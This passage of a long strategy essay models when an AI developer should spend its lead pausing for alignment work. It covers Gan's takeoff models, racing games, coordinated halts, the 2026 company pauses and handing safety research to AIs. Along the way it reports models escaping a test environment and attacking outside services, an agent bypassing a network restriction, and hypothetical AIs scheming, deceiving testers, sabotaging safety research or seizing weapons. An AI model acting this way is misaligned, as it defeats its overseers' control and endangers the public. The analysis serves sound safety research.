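| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1.3 times |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 1.9 times |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 5.3 times |

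Capability rises slowly for a year, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months. Three quarters of the hazard falls in those three months, so most of it is still ahead at month 15. But by then the value of a month's pause has dropped by two thirds, mainly because the model has become much more dangerous to keep in use. That value reaches zero at month 15.9, and pausing after that at the usual effort raises the risk.

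The month when pausing stops helping depends on what the company does with the compute that a pause frees up. If it moves that compute to safety research, it learns about safety 2.16 times as fast, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, safety knowledge still grows at half the usual rate, from sources such as studying models in use, and pausing helps until month 14.8.

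### How much the start date matters

Gan next compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research. In some versions, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. In others, half of what researchers learn from the first model is useless by the time the last one arrives.

| Productivity at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that lasts | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
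|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Higher productivity later in takeoff doesn't by itself justify waiting. If early knowledge lasts, a year of learning at the start removes 89 percent of all later hazard. Faster research later could remove at most the other 11 percent, and the developer would face some danger without protection while waiting. If early knowledge is lost but productivity doesn't rise, the best time to start is two months later, but the delay gains only 0.03 percentage points. The best start moves to month 9.2 only when productivity rises and early knowledge is also lost.

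Even then, waiting lowers the risk by only about three points. Waiting when an early pause would be better raises the risk by more. If productivity stays constant and all knowledge lasts, a pause that starts in month 9.2 leaves a risk of about 24 percent instead of 15. A developer that thinks only the first and last rows of the table are possible, and has to choose between their two dates, should wait only if it gives the last row a probability of at least three quarters.

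Very late pauses do much worse if productivity stays constant. Starting the same year-long pause in month 15 leaves a risk of 50 percent, and starting it in month 17 raises the risk to about 81 percent, which is worse than not pausing at all. The developer would spend its whole lead keeping a highly dangerous model in use, when little capability growth remains to be made safer.

A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting to pause. If takeoff needs 36 months instead of 18 to reach full speed, and if productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is month 26. Waiting until then lowers the risk by about six percentage points compared with pausing immediately.

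A legal limit on monthly hazard can also force a developer to delay its pause. Gan considers a limit of 0.15 a month, with tripled productivity and half of early knowledge lost. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. Knowledge from an earlier pause would have faded too much to keep the final models under the limit, while a later pause would begin after the hazard had exceeded it. In this example, the limit raises the total risk over the takeoff, because the best permitted pause leaves a risk of 32 percent, compared with 27 percent for a pause in month 9.2.

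### What the model takes for granted

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and its figures for safety productivity are not measurements. Gan chose *m* so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, matching the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. The model's agreement with those figures is therefore not evidence that they are correct.

The fit also depends on when the year is used. It treats the regime that achieves 40 percent as a pause at the start of takeoff, although the AI Futures Project wants companies to slow down most near the end. For a year's pause in month 12 to produce the same 40 percent, safety research would have to be about 55 percent more productive than Gan assumes.

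A more serious limitation is that AI helps little with safety research in Gan's scenario. By the end of takeoff, AI makes capability research ten times as fast for the same amount of compute. The main version includes no such speedup for safety research, and the timing comparison includes at most a threefold rise in safety productivity. Someone who expects AI to help both kinds of research equally should also allow for a tenfold rise.

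Suppose safety productivity rises tenfold, all knowledge remains useful, and the hazards at full speed stay the same. A one-month pause that shifts the freed compute to safety research would then raise the chance of survival by about 13 percentage points if taken around month 15.5, compared with less than 7 points if taken at the start. A year-long pause would do best much earlier, around month 6, and would raise the chance of survival by only about one point more than an immediate year-long pause.

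The best time to pause depends on how long the pause can last. A year of research removes most of the remaining hazard whenever it happens, so a year-long pause should begin before the developer has passed through much danger. A month of research removes only a small part of the hazard, so a month-long pause should come when that research achieves the most. On these assumptions, a company with a month of lead should wait until late in takeoff, while a government that can secure a year should start much sooner.

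The main version of the model also includes no danger after takeoff ends, so a pause in the last few days would do almost nothing to reduce the modeled danger. In Bostrom's model, all the danger of takeover comes after the pause. The two models' conclusions about late pauses differ partly because the danger comes at different times.

Gan tests this assumption on a rule that makes companies use older models for AI research, set to delay no milestone by more than a year. Most of the delay comes near the end of takeoff. The rule lowers the risk by 7 percentage points in the main scenario, but by 30 points if the final model remains dangerous after takeoff, 19 if safety productivity triples, and 36 if safety research speeds up as the company's compute grows.

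Rules that reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research add time earlier in takeoff, and they lower the risk by 59 points in the main scenario. But they also raise safety research's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

Growing compute gives another reason to pause early. A company that pauses while its compute keeps growing can move through later capability levels faster, so it spends less time with the most dangerous models. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. It adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard during the pause but avoids 0.201 afterwards. The same pause raises the risk if it starts at month 12.8 or later.

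This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If a jump in capability is more dangerous when it happens quickly, the saving could turn into a loss. So a developer shouldn't choose an early pause just because it expects to catch up quickly.

### Pausing when AI could take over safety research

In the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, the timing of the pause depends on AI capability rather than the date. By default, the leading company continues until its AIs are capable enough to run further AI development and safety research, if people could trust them. It then pauses and tries to make them trustworthy enough to be handed that work.

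At that level, the AIs can already do much of the safety work. More capable AIs would be harder to control and might not speed up the work much, because people would still have to check the results. In Gan's formula, the company delays its pause while AI help is raising *m*, but pauses before *w* becomes too large. A company whose AIs were more useful for safety research than expected could pause at a lower level.

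The roadmap's advice to save some lead for after the handoff is compatible with Gan's finding that a developer should use either its whole lead or none of it, because Gan's model ends with takeoff and has no later stage to save time for. If danger continues after the handoff, the developer should end the pause once another month would be more useful to the AIs than to the people preparing them.

With a large lead, the company could pause early as well as before handoff. If security is poor and the rival makes progress mainly by copying the leader, slowing down early uses up little lead, because the rival slows down too.

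A plan to pause late also requires the company to recognise the right moment. In Gan's scenario, a company moving at full speed that plans to pause in month 15 but reacts two months late will have gone from about halfway up the capability scale to three quarters. The company would need to test its models often and decide in advance who can order a pause, because weeks of argument could use up the time when pausing still helps.

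### Facts that would favour early or late use

How much AI speeds up safety research matters most for a developer with little lead. In the table of short pauses above, safety research would have to be 1.9 times as productive by month 15, or 5.3 times by month 17, to make up for the added danger. To estimate the speed-up, the developer could give similar safety projects to teams with and without the latest models and compare how long they take. The comparison should include difficult conceptual work, since a large speed-up in programming might do little for alignment if researchers still didn't know what to build.

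Developers can also test how well safety methods developed on last year's models protect this year's. If most still work, early research can help with more of the later models. If they often fail after a jump in capability, developers have more reason to save time for models close to the final one. However, success across several small improvements would be weak evidence that the methods will keep working after a change that has not happened yet, such as a model learning to deceive its testers.

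The hazard during a pause depends on how well the developer can contain its model. In Gan's scenario, a pause at month 17 with the usual research effort would break even only if better containment cut this hazard by about 70 percent. A company might achieve that by withdrawing the model from customers and restricting what it can do internally. If the model could still escape or sabotage the safety research, the company should pause sooner, at a capability level where its controls work.

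A developer can sometimes gain early safety knowledge without using its lead. It can move compute from customers to safety research and leave capability research alone, so no milestone arrives late. In Gan's main scenario, such a rule lowers the risk by 29 percentage points, and by 7 to 44 points across ten versions of the safety technology. The company loses revenue, but it can begin learning at the start of takeoff and still have its whole lead available near the end.

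## Using up a lead when a rival is close behind

The earlier examples assume that nobody else can launch first. If a rival is close behind, each month the leader spends on safety also raises the chance that the rival launches a less safe system first. The leader may then do better to launch even though more safety work would still improve its own system.

### When another month is worth spending

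Let *s* be the chance that the leader's launch would succeed and *q* the chance that the rival's would. Let *o* now stand for the chance that the rival overtakes the leader and launches first. The overall chance of alignment success is

(1 − *o*)*s* + *oq*.

Another month of safety work raises *s*, but this helps only if the leader stays ahead, which has probability 1 − *o*. The month also raises *o*. Each added point of *o* replaces a launch that succeeds with probability *s* by one that succeeds with probability *q*. The month is therefore worth spending if

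(1 − *o*) × (gain in *s*) > (rise in *o*) × (*s* − *q*).

Take two invented cases in which *q* is 0.2, *o* starts at zero and each month adds five percentage points to it. If *s* is 0.6 and a month of work would add 3 points, the leader gains 3 points and loses 5 percent of 0.4, or 2 points, so it should spend the month. If *s* is 0.9 and a month would add only half a point, the leader loses 5 percent of 0.7, or 3.5 points, and should keep the month. (The rule leaves out a small interaction between the two changes. Including it, the month adds 0.85 points in the first case and costs 3 in the second.)

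A month of lead that is worth using now may not be worth using later. If every month in the first case adds the same 3 points to *s* and 5 points to *o*, overall success peaks at about 62 percent after three months and is below the original 60 percent after seven. Later months are worth less because the leader is less likely to be the one that launches, and because losing the race does more harm when the leader's system is safer.

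A rival affects the best launch date in much the same way as background risk. Suppose the rival has a constant chance *θ* of overtaking in any month, given that it has not done so yet, and safety work removes a fraction *r* of the probability of failure each month. The leader should launch when its risk of failure falls to

*θ*(1 − *q*)/(*r* + *θ*).

When *q* is zero, this is the earlier threshold *h*/(*r* + *h*), with the danger from the rival replacing the other dangers. If *θ* is 0.05, *r* is 0.075 and *q* is 0.2, the leader should launch at a 32 percent risk. A 5 percent monthly chance of losing the race adds up to 46 percent over a year, while the yearly mortality of people now alive is about 2.5 percent. A close rival can therefore end a wait long before the other harms of delay would.

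### How much safer the leader is than its rival

Using up a lead does little harm when the leader is not much safer than its rival. If the leader has a 25 percent chance of success, which is Lifland's figure for a race, and the rival has a 20 percent chance, raising *o* by five percentage points lowers the overall chance of success by only a quarter of a point. If both have the same chance, falling behind doesn't lower the chance of alignment success. Someone who expects the leader's launch to go badly therefore has little reason to protect its lead, unless the rival's launch would almost certainly fail.

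A government may still care who wins. If it values a rival's aligned superintelligence half as much as its own, it should count *q* as 0.1 instead of 0.2. If it sees no value in a rival's success, it should count *q* as zero, and the first month in the 60 percent case only breaks even. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find second place unacceptable might accept a more than 10 percent chance that humans lose control.

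Leaders may also overrate their own *s*. People who think a project is too dangerous tend to leave it or never join, so those in charge of the leading project will probably be more confident than a neutral observer. Rivals can make the same mistake. Suppose two developers each have a 50 percent chance of success, but each believes that its own chance is 80 percent and the other's is 30. Each thinks that a five-point rise in *o* would lower the overall chance of success by 2.5 points, when in fact it would not change it. Both may then refuse to spend months that would make the outcome safer.

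A leader can also overcorrect for overconfidence. In the two cases above, wrongly keeping the month at *s* = 0.6 loses 0.85 points, while wrongly spending it at *s* = 0.9 loses about 3. A leader that cannot tell which value of *s* applies should spend the month only if it thinks *s* = 0.6 is at least 78 percent likely.

Making the rival safer also reduces the risk of using up a lead. If *o* is 0.2, raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 6 percentage points to the overall chance of success, and any later rise in *o* then lowers that chance by less. The leader could raise *q* by sharing its safety methods, provided that they don't also speed up the rival's capability work.

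### How long the lead is

The AI Futures Project's estimates of a four-to-eight-month lead and a year to catch up refer to the United States and China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates a lead of about eight months, which it attributes to the United States having roughly ten times China's AI compute. It expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

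Policy could lengthen this lead. The Institute for Progress thinks stricter export controls could raise the American compute advantage to well over 100 times, which would add several months. By one US industry estimate, stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, known as distillation, could add about seven more months. The institute thinks the lead might exceed two years in the best case.

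A leading company may be only a few months ahead of its closest competitor, as Bostrom thought. If it pauses alone, *o* includes the chance that any competitor, American or foreign, overtakes it. If a rule slows every American company, *o* includes only the chance that a foreign competitor does.

The chance of losing the lead may rise very unevenly during a halt. Suppose a leader thinks its rival would need between 6 and 18 months to catch up, with every time in that range equally likely. The first six months of a halt then add nothing to *o*, and each month after that adds about eight points. If *s* is 0.6, *q* is 0.2 and a month of work adds 3 points, the leader should halt for six months and no longer.

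### How copying makes slowing cheaper

A halted leader can stay ahead for longer than its original lead because a rival that copies has less and less left to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a gap in capability, *G*, that the rival closes in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount *a* each month, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of whatever gap remains. The rival therefore advances at *a* + *δG*. If the leader halts with a gap of *G*₀, the rival catches up after

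ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.

The ratio *u* is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If the original lead was six months and the rival needs twelve to catch up, *u* must be about 3.9, so copying accounts for about 80 percent of the rival's progress. With the same catch-up time, that share would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Gan infers these shares from the AI Futures Project's two judgments, and they would change if either judgment did.

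The leader can often slow down a lot without losing its lead. In the version with constant speeds, the rival never overtakes as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the rival's own research. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, that minimum is only a fifth of the leader's full speed. Halving its speed for two years would give the leader twelve extra months, and the rival would still need about seven months to catch up if the leader then stopped. A twelve-month halt would give the leader the same extra time but let the rival catch up.

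The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. According to the Institute for Progress, AI companies can't yet stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If China can steal each new American model soon after it's finished, then racing to build superhuman AI in the US also gets China there sooner. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capability work while improving security as fast as possible could even give the US a larger lead by the time models become superhuman.

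If a rival has already stolen the leader's newest model, it can keep building on that model with its own researchers and chips, so each month the leader pauses after the theft shortens the lead by a month. Better protection against copying lengthens the lead, but a rival that relies on its own research no longer slows down when the leader does, so a pause would use up the longer lead month for month too.

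Slowing down late in takeoff can be especially risky when a rival keeps racing. In Gan's calibration, a cap on monthly risk and a rule that makes companies use older models for AI research both lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall chance of one. Both policies add delay near the end of takeoff, which lets a less careful rival catch up when systems are very capable. It may therefore be worth using a short lead earlier, even if it would do the most good late in takeoff for a leader with no rival.

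### What racing models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models why developers might race even when they would all be safer going slowly. In the model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, each of several teams chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins the race. The probability that the winner avoids disaster equals its safety level. A team that cuts safety is more likely to win, which gives its competitors a reason to cut theirs.

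How much safety the leader can choose without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead and how much the teams dislike losing to one another. Suppose a team values its own safe victory at 1 and a competitor's at 1 − *e*, and that everyone knows how capable the others are. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a chance *x* of avoiding disaster, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than *x* − Δ. That is worthwhile only if *x* − Δ exceeds (1 − *e*)*x*, which means *x* must be above Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose safety of up to Δ/*e*, and halving *e* raises that limit as much as doubling the lead. A lead of 0.3 supports a 60 percent chance of avoiding disaster when *e* is 0.5, but only 30 percent when *e* is 1.

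Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize but can still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the same resources among more firms makes them favour speed more and raises the risk of catastrophe if a firm succeeds. Merging projects or limiting their resources helps in some circumstances.

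Self-interested firms can sometimes restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time, up to a full speed of 1, while safety advances at a steady rate *g* below 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. If both firms race at full speed instead of matching safety's pace, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows to that pace alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival keeps advancing at full speed.

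If the hazard of disaster is below the first of these two quantities, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace indefinitely. If it is above the second, a firm would rather slow down even against a rival that always races. Between them, either racing or a safe pace can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two quantities are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. If the leader slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then slows too, a permanently safe period begins. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

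The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, and they would find restraint easier if they cared more about everyone else. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress has longer to build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, firms keep to the safe pace only if they discover each other's progress soon enough.

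Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the 75 percent scenario to three competing laboratories. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, while a month's head start improves its odds of winning a commercial prize against a given competitor by about 8 percent. A laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if this lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the laboratories acted together to maximise their joint profits, they would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. Their takeoff would then last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

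One laboratory acting alone can achieve only part of that gain. If it slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others reduce the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring. A foreign rival also limits what the three can do together. If they can delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, their best common rule leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

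Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the speed the scenario assumes, so the model can't show that competition is why real companies move quickly. The model does help distinguish safety rules from limits on speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, asks for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, making every laboratory use 25 percent of its compute for safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the risk only to 54 percent, because the laboratories race harder when research is safer.

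In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just chosen it. They didn't face the consequences that a developer would, but the result is a reason to expect one competitor's visible recklessness to spread.

### The case for a coordinated halt

If every developer stops, *o* stays at zero and overall success equals *s*. The leader then weighs further safety gains only against deaths and background risk. In the earlier case with *s* at 0.9, a month of work added half a point, but the risk from the rival took away 3.5. If the halt holds, nothing is lost to the rival, and the gain of half a point a month, or six points a year, is well above the 2.2 points a year that would justify waiting for the sake of people now alive.

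*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the usual argument against slowing down, which is that if one country does not build superintelligence, another will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement to slow down needs some means of enforcement. In Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case, however, a firm that expects its rival to slow down does best to slow down too. How much enforcement a halt needs therefore depends partly on whether governments fear catastrophe more than they value getting ahead.

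By Gan's figures, a one-year pause by two racing countries is only slightly safer than a one-year pause by the leader alone. If neither pauses, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers it to 29 percent, and a pause by both lowers it to 27 percent. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. If the leader paused alone for more than a year, the rival would overtake it, but a two-year joint pause would lower the risk to 7 percent.

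That last figure depends heavily on what happens after one country finishes. Gan assumes that the first country to finish takeoff also removes the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by defending against it. If the second country instead finishes with its own, weaker safety research, the risk is 79 percent even with the same two-year pause. A pause would then have to improve the rival's safety as well as the leader's, for example by committing both countries to the same safety research.

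Under an agreement, the counterpart of *o* is the chance that one side secretly advances. Gan gives an example in which a country values a joint pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If discovery leads back to a race, cheating with a probability *d* of discovery is worth 3.2 − 2.2*d*. This equals the value of the pause when *d* is about 32 percent, so inspectors can deter cheating without being able to catch most of it. At that detection rate, though, a country that cheats anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

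Deterrence becomes harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep acquiring chips. In Gan's calibration, a rival that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts after two years needs fewer than six, which leaves inspectors less time to detect the cheating. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. These payoffs are invented, but a pause of several years, like the one in *AI 2040*, would face the same problem.

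The chips built up during a pause could make the next takeoff very fast, so the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". Even an imperfect agreement may be better than a race. The leader should compare the monthly chance that the agreement fails with the monthly chance of being overtaken by a rival without one, and consider how much time it would have to respond in each case.

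### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

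The rival formula partly supports this change, because a month's pause is more likely to lose the lead when competitors are close. But lacking a lead isn't always a reason to continue. Suppose Anthropic's chance of success were 30 percent and a competitor's 20, and that a month's pause added 3 points to Anthropic's chance but also 15 points to the chance that the competitor overtook it. The pause would still raise the overall chance of success by about one point. A policy based only on the size of the lead leaves out how dangerous the company's own launch would be.

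Leading companies paused some of their work later in the year. The Institute for Progress recounts that in July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training through rewards) aimed at deploying its latest models. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

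OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Soon afterwards, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

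These decisions are evidence that leading companies will accept some delay even when no rule binds their competitors. They are weaker evidence about whether a company would use months of its lead for alignment before anything had gone wrong. OpenAI acted after its models had escaped its controls, and the summer pauses lasted only weeks, while other work continued. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at around the same time, so each probably lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone.

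Nobody appears to have measured how much catastrophic risk the pauses removed. If a year of safety work halves the risk of failure, two weeks would remove less than 3 percent of that risk, which would be very hard to detect. The companies could more easily test whether their new safeguards prevent the kinds of escape that led to the pauses. OpenAI's September incident, less than a month after it restarted its largest run, suggests the summer's work had not fully solved that problem.

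## When more lead is worth a loss of assurance

A developer can sometimes gain time by accepting more danger. It might skip tests to get further ahead of a rival, or let AI systems it only partly trusts do work that could win a longer delay. Whether this makes sense depends on how much danger it adds and how much the extra time would raise the chance that alignment succeeds.

### The break-even risk

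Let *s*₀ be the chance of success without the extra lead and *s*₁ the chance with it. To get the lead, the developer accepts an additional one-off probability *c* of irreversible failure now. If the early and later risks are independent, the overall chance of success becomes (1 − *c*)*s*₁. The trade therefore pays only if

*c* < 1 − *s*₀/*s*₁.

The table gives the largest acceptable *c* for a year that halves the danger, using the three meanings of "halving" compared earlier.

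| Chance of success now | If the year halves the probability of failure | If it halves the cumulative hazard | If it halves the odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 49.5% |
| 25% | 60% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 29.3% | 25% |
| 80% | 11.1% | 10.6% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The higher the chance of success already is, the less assurance it makes sense to give up for another year of lead. If the year halves the odds of failure, it raises a 25 percent chance of success to 40 percent. That 15-point gain justifies up to a 37.5 percent risk of early failure, because an early failure would destroy only a 40 percent chance of success. If the chance of success is already 95 percent, an early failure would almost always ruin a launch that was going to succeed, so the acceptable risk is about the same as the gain in percentage points.

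On the odds curve, the most risk a developer should accept for another year of lead is exactly half the current probability of failure. Each year of successful work raises the chance of success that the next trade puts at risk, so a developer that keeps making such trades should demand more assurance each time. If it starts with a 25 percent chance of success, it could accept a risk of up to 37.5 percent for the first year, 30 percent for the second and 21 percent for the third.

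The table leaves out people who die during the extra year. If we count only people now alive, use Bostrom's mortality figures and assume that the year halves the probability of failure, the limit is 59 percent at a 25 percent chance of success, 9 percent at 80 percent, and only about 0.2 percent at 95 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an irreversible failure that precisely, so an optimist who gives much weight to people now alive should hardly ever make the trade.

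### Racing now to slow down later

One way to make this trade is to move fast now and use the lead for safety work later. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei proposed that the United States use export controls on AI chips to build a lead over China, then "spend" part of it on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He thought a lead of one or two years could decide whether developers had a reliable way to inspect powerful AI when it arrived. If both countries reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected any slowdown to be essentially impossible.

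Such a lead might still be too short by his own dates. He would bet strongly on reliable interpretability within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Two extra years after 2027 would end in 2029, before the earliest date in his range. Anthropic's more ambitious goal was to have tools by 2027 that could detect most problems in models.

Export controls slow the rival, so they don't require the leader to test its own models less, whereas racing ahead often does. In the earlier example, the leader could reach superintelligence in month 18 and the rival arrives in month 30. If the leader skips tests, it gets there in month 12 and can pause for 18 months instead of 12. But it still has to launch by month 30, so it gains no time overall and only exchanges six months of slower development for six more months with the finished system.

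This exchange is worthwhile only if late months are more productive than early ones, because otherwise the leader accepts the early risk and gains nothing. Suppose the early half-year would have multiplied the odds of success by 1.2, while another half-year with the finished system multiplies them by 2. Trading the first for the second then raises a 25 percent chance of success to 36 percent, which justifies an early risk of up to 30 percent.

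The rival may also speed up in response. If it now arrives in month 24, the leader can still pause for only 12 months and has lost the early half-year of safety work. The chance of success then falls from 25 to 22 percent, even if racing adds no early risk. Such a speed-up is a serious possibility if the rival copies the leader's models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call for a slower pace, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers "must make wise use of the time we gain". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, but insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake.

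In November, Anthropic gave up some of its lead to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January. The delay is better evidence than the summer's pauses that a company will use lead for safety before something goes wrong. But Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, so at least one competitor did not wait.

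Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If safety work halves the odds of failure every year, six weeks would raise a 25 percent chance of success to 26.5 percent. A developer starting at 25 percent should therefore accept at most a 6 percent early risk to gain the six weeks, and one starting at 80 percent should accept at most 1.5 percent.

### Using AI systems to buy time

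AI systems might also help people obtain a longer delay. *When you plan according to your AI timelines* (Ladish, 2023) describes using a limited AI, aligned well enough to accept correction, to negotiate for more time. Ladish thinks that in over 80 percent of the futures where people build aligned AI far more powerful than civilisation, they will probably have gained more than five years in this way or by agreeing to wait. His estimate covers only futures where alignment succeeds, so it doesn't show how often attempts to gain time work. If alignment succeeds in 25 percent of all futures, his estimate implies that it succeeds without such a delay in fewer than 5 percent of all futures.

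The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* suggests several ways AI could gain time. It could help design systems for checking that data centres comply with an agreement, including systems that show inspectors whether a country has complied without revealing its other secrets. It could search for secret projects or produce demonstrations that persuade governments of the danger. The roadmap also considers weapons research that would help the leader hold back rivals, but misaligned AIs might seize the weapons.

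The roadmap adds that AI may start to speed up safety research well before it becomes very useful for some of this work. In that case, a developer might have to build more dangerous models to get help with slowing down, which would raise *c*.

Suppose a company could use poorly tested AIs to help negotiate an agreement. Doing so would add a 10 percent risk of early failure and give an even chance of gaining two more years, each of which would halve the odds of failure. If the company's chance of success started at 25 percent, two more years would raise it to 57 percent. Allowing for the early risk and the even chance of no agreement, the gamble would raise the overall chance to 37 percent. If the company started at 80 percent, the same gamble would lower its overall chance to 78 percent.

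The company may be able to reduce the early risk before it starts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and objects to treating it as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Suppose three months of testing would cut the early risk in the example from 10 to 2 percent. If the chance of success starts at 25 percent, the company should test first unless the delay would reduce the chance of an agreement from 50 percent to below about 40 percent.

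Some tasks also require less trust in the AIs that do them. People can check much of the work on verification technology by asking one team to defeat a system that another has built. Diplomatic advice is harder to check, since governments may not learn for years whether it was good. A developer can therefore use AIs to work on verification technology before it has tested them enough to let them guide negotiations.

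### Handing off sooner

The AIs will need some lead after the handoff, so a developer with a short lead also has to decide how much to spend making them trustworthy first.

The case for handing off early depends on how much human checking slows the work. Suppose a rival is three months from a dangerous system, and dealing with it safely would take people 20 years of research. To finish in time, AIs would have to work 80 times as fast as people. If people had to understand and approve every step, and that slowed the AIs to ten times human speed, they would finish only two and a half years' worth of the research.

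*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends handing off to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety work and strategy. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme, which means secretly pursuing their own aims while appearing aligned. They would still be fast, perhaps more than 30 times as fast as people. Preparing a safe handoff would take people at least a few months anyway, so waiting for a faster AI would save little time.

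The hope is that the first AIs, though imperfect, are good enough to make each new generation more trustworthy. Redwood Research tentatively estimates that, with a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as one month, these AIs have a more than 90 percent chance of managing the remaining risks. This assumes that they are not scheming, and Redwood considers ensuring that to be a large part of the difficulty.

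If one month of lead gives the AIs exactly a 90 percent chance of success, a second month could raise that to 100 percent at most. By the break-even formula, the developer should give up at most 10 percent of its chance of a good handoff to provide the second month. If the second month would raise the AIs' chance only to 95 percent, the limit is about 5 percent. The first month could be worth much more. If the AIs had only a 45 percent chance with no lead, leaving them one month would justify losing up to half the chance of a good handoff.

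The AIs may also be able to extend their lead. If they have one month left but need three to make the next generation safe, they would have to gain two more, for example by reaching an agreement with rivals or sharing safety methods that make a rival's launch less dangerous. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that aligned AIs might slow progress within weeks, because they would probably be better than people at negotiating and building technology for cooperation. However, a rival would have to trust AIs that its competitor had built.

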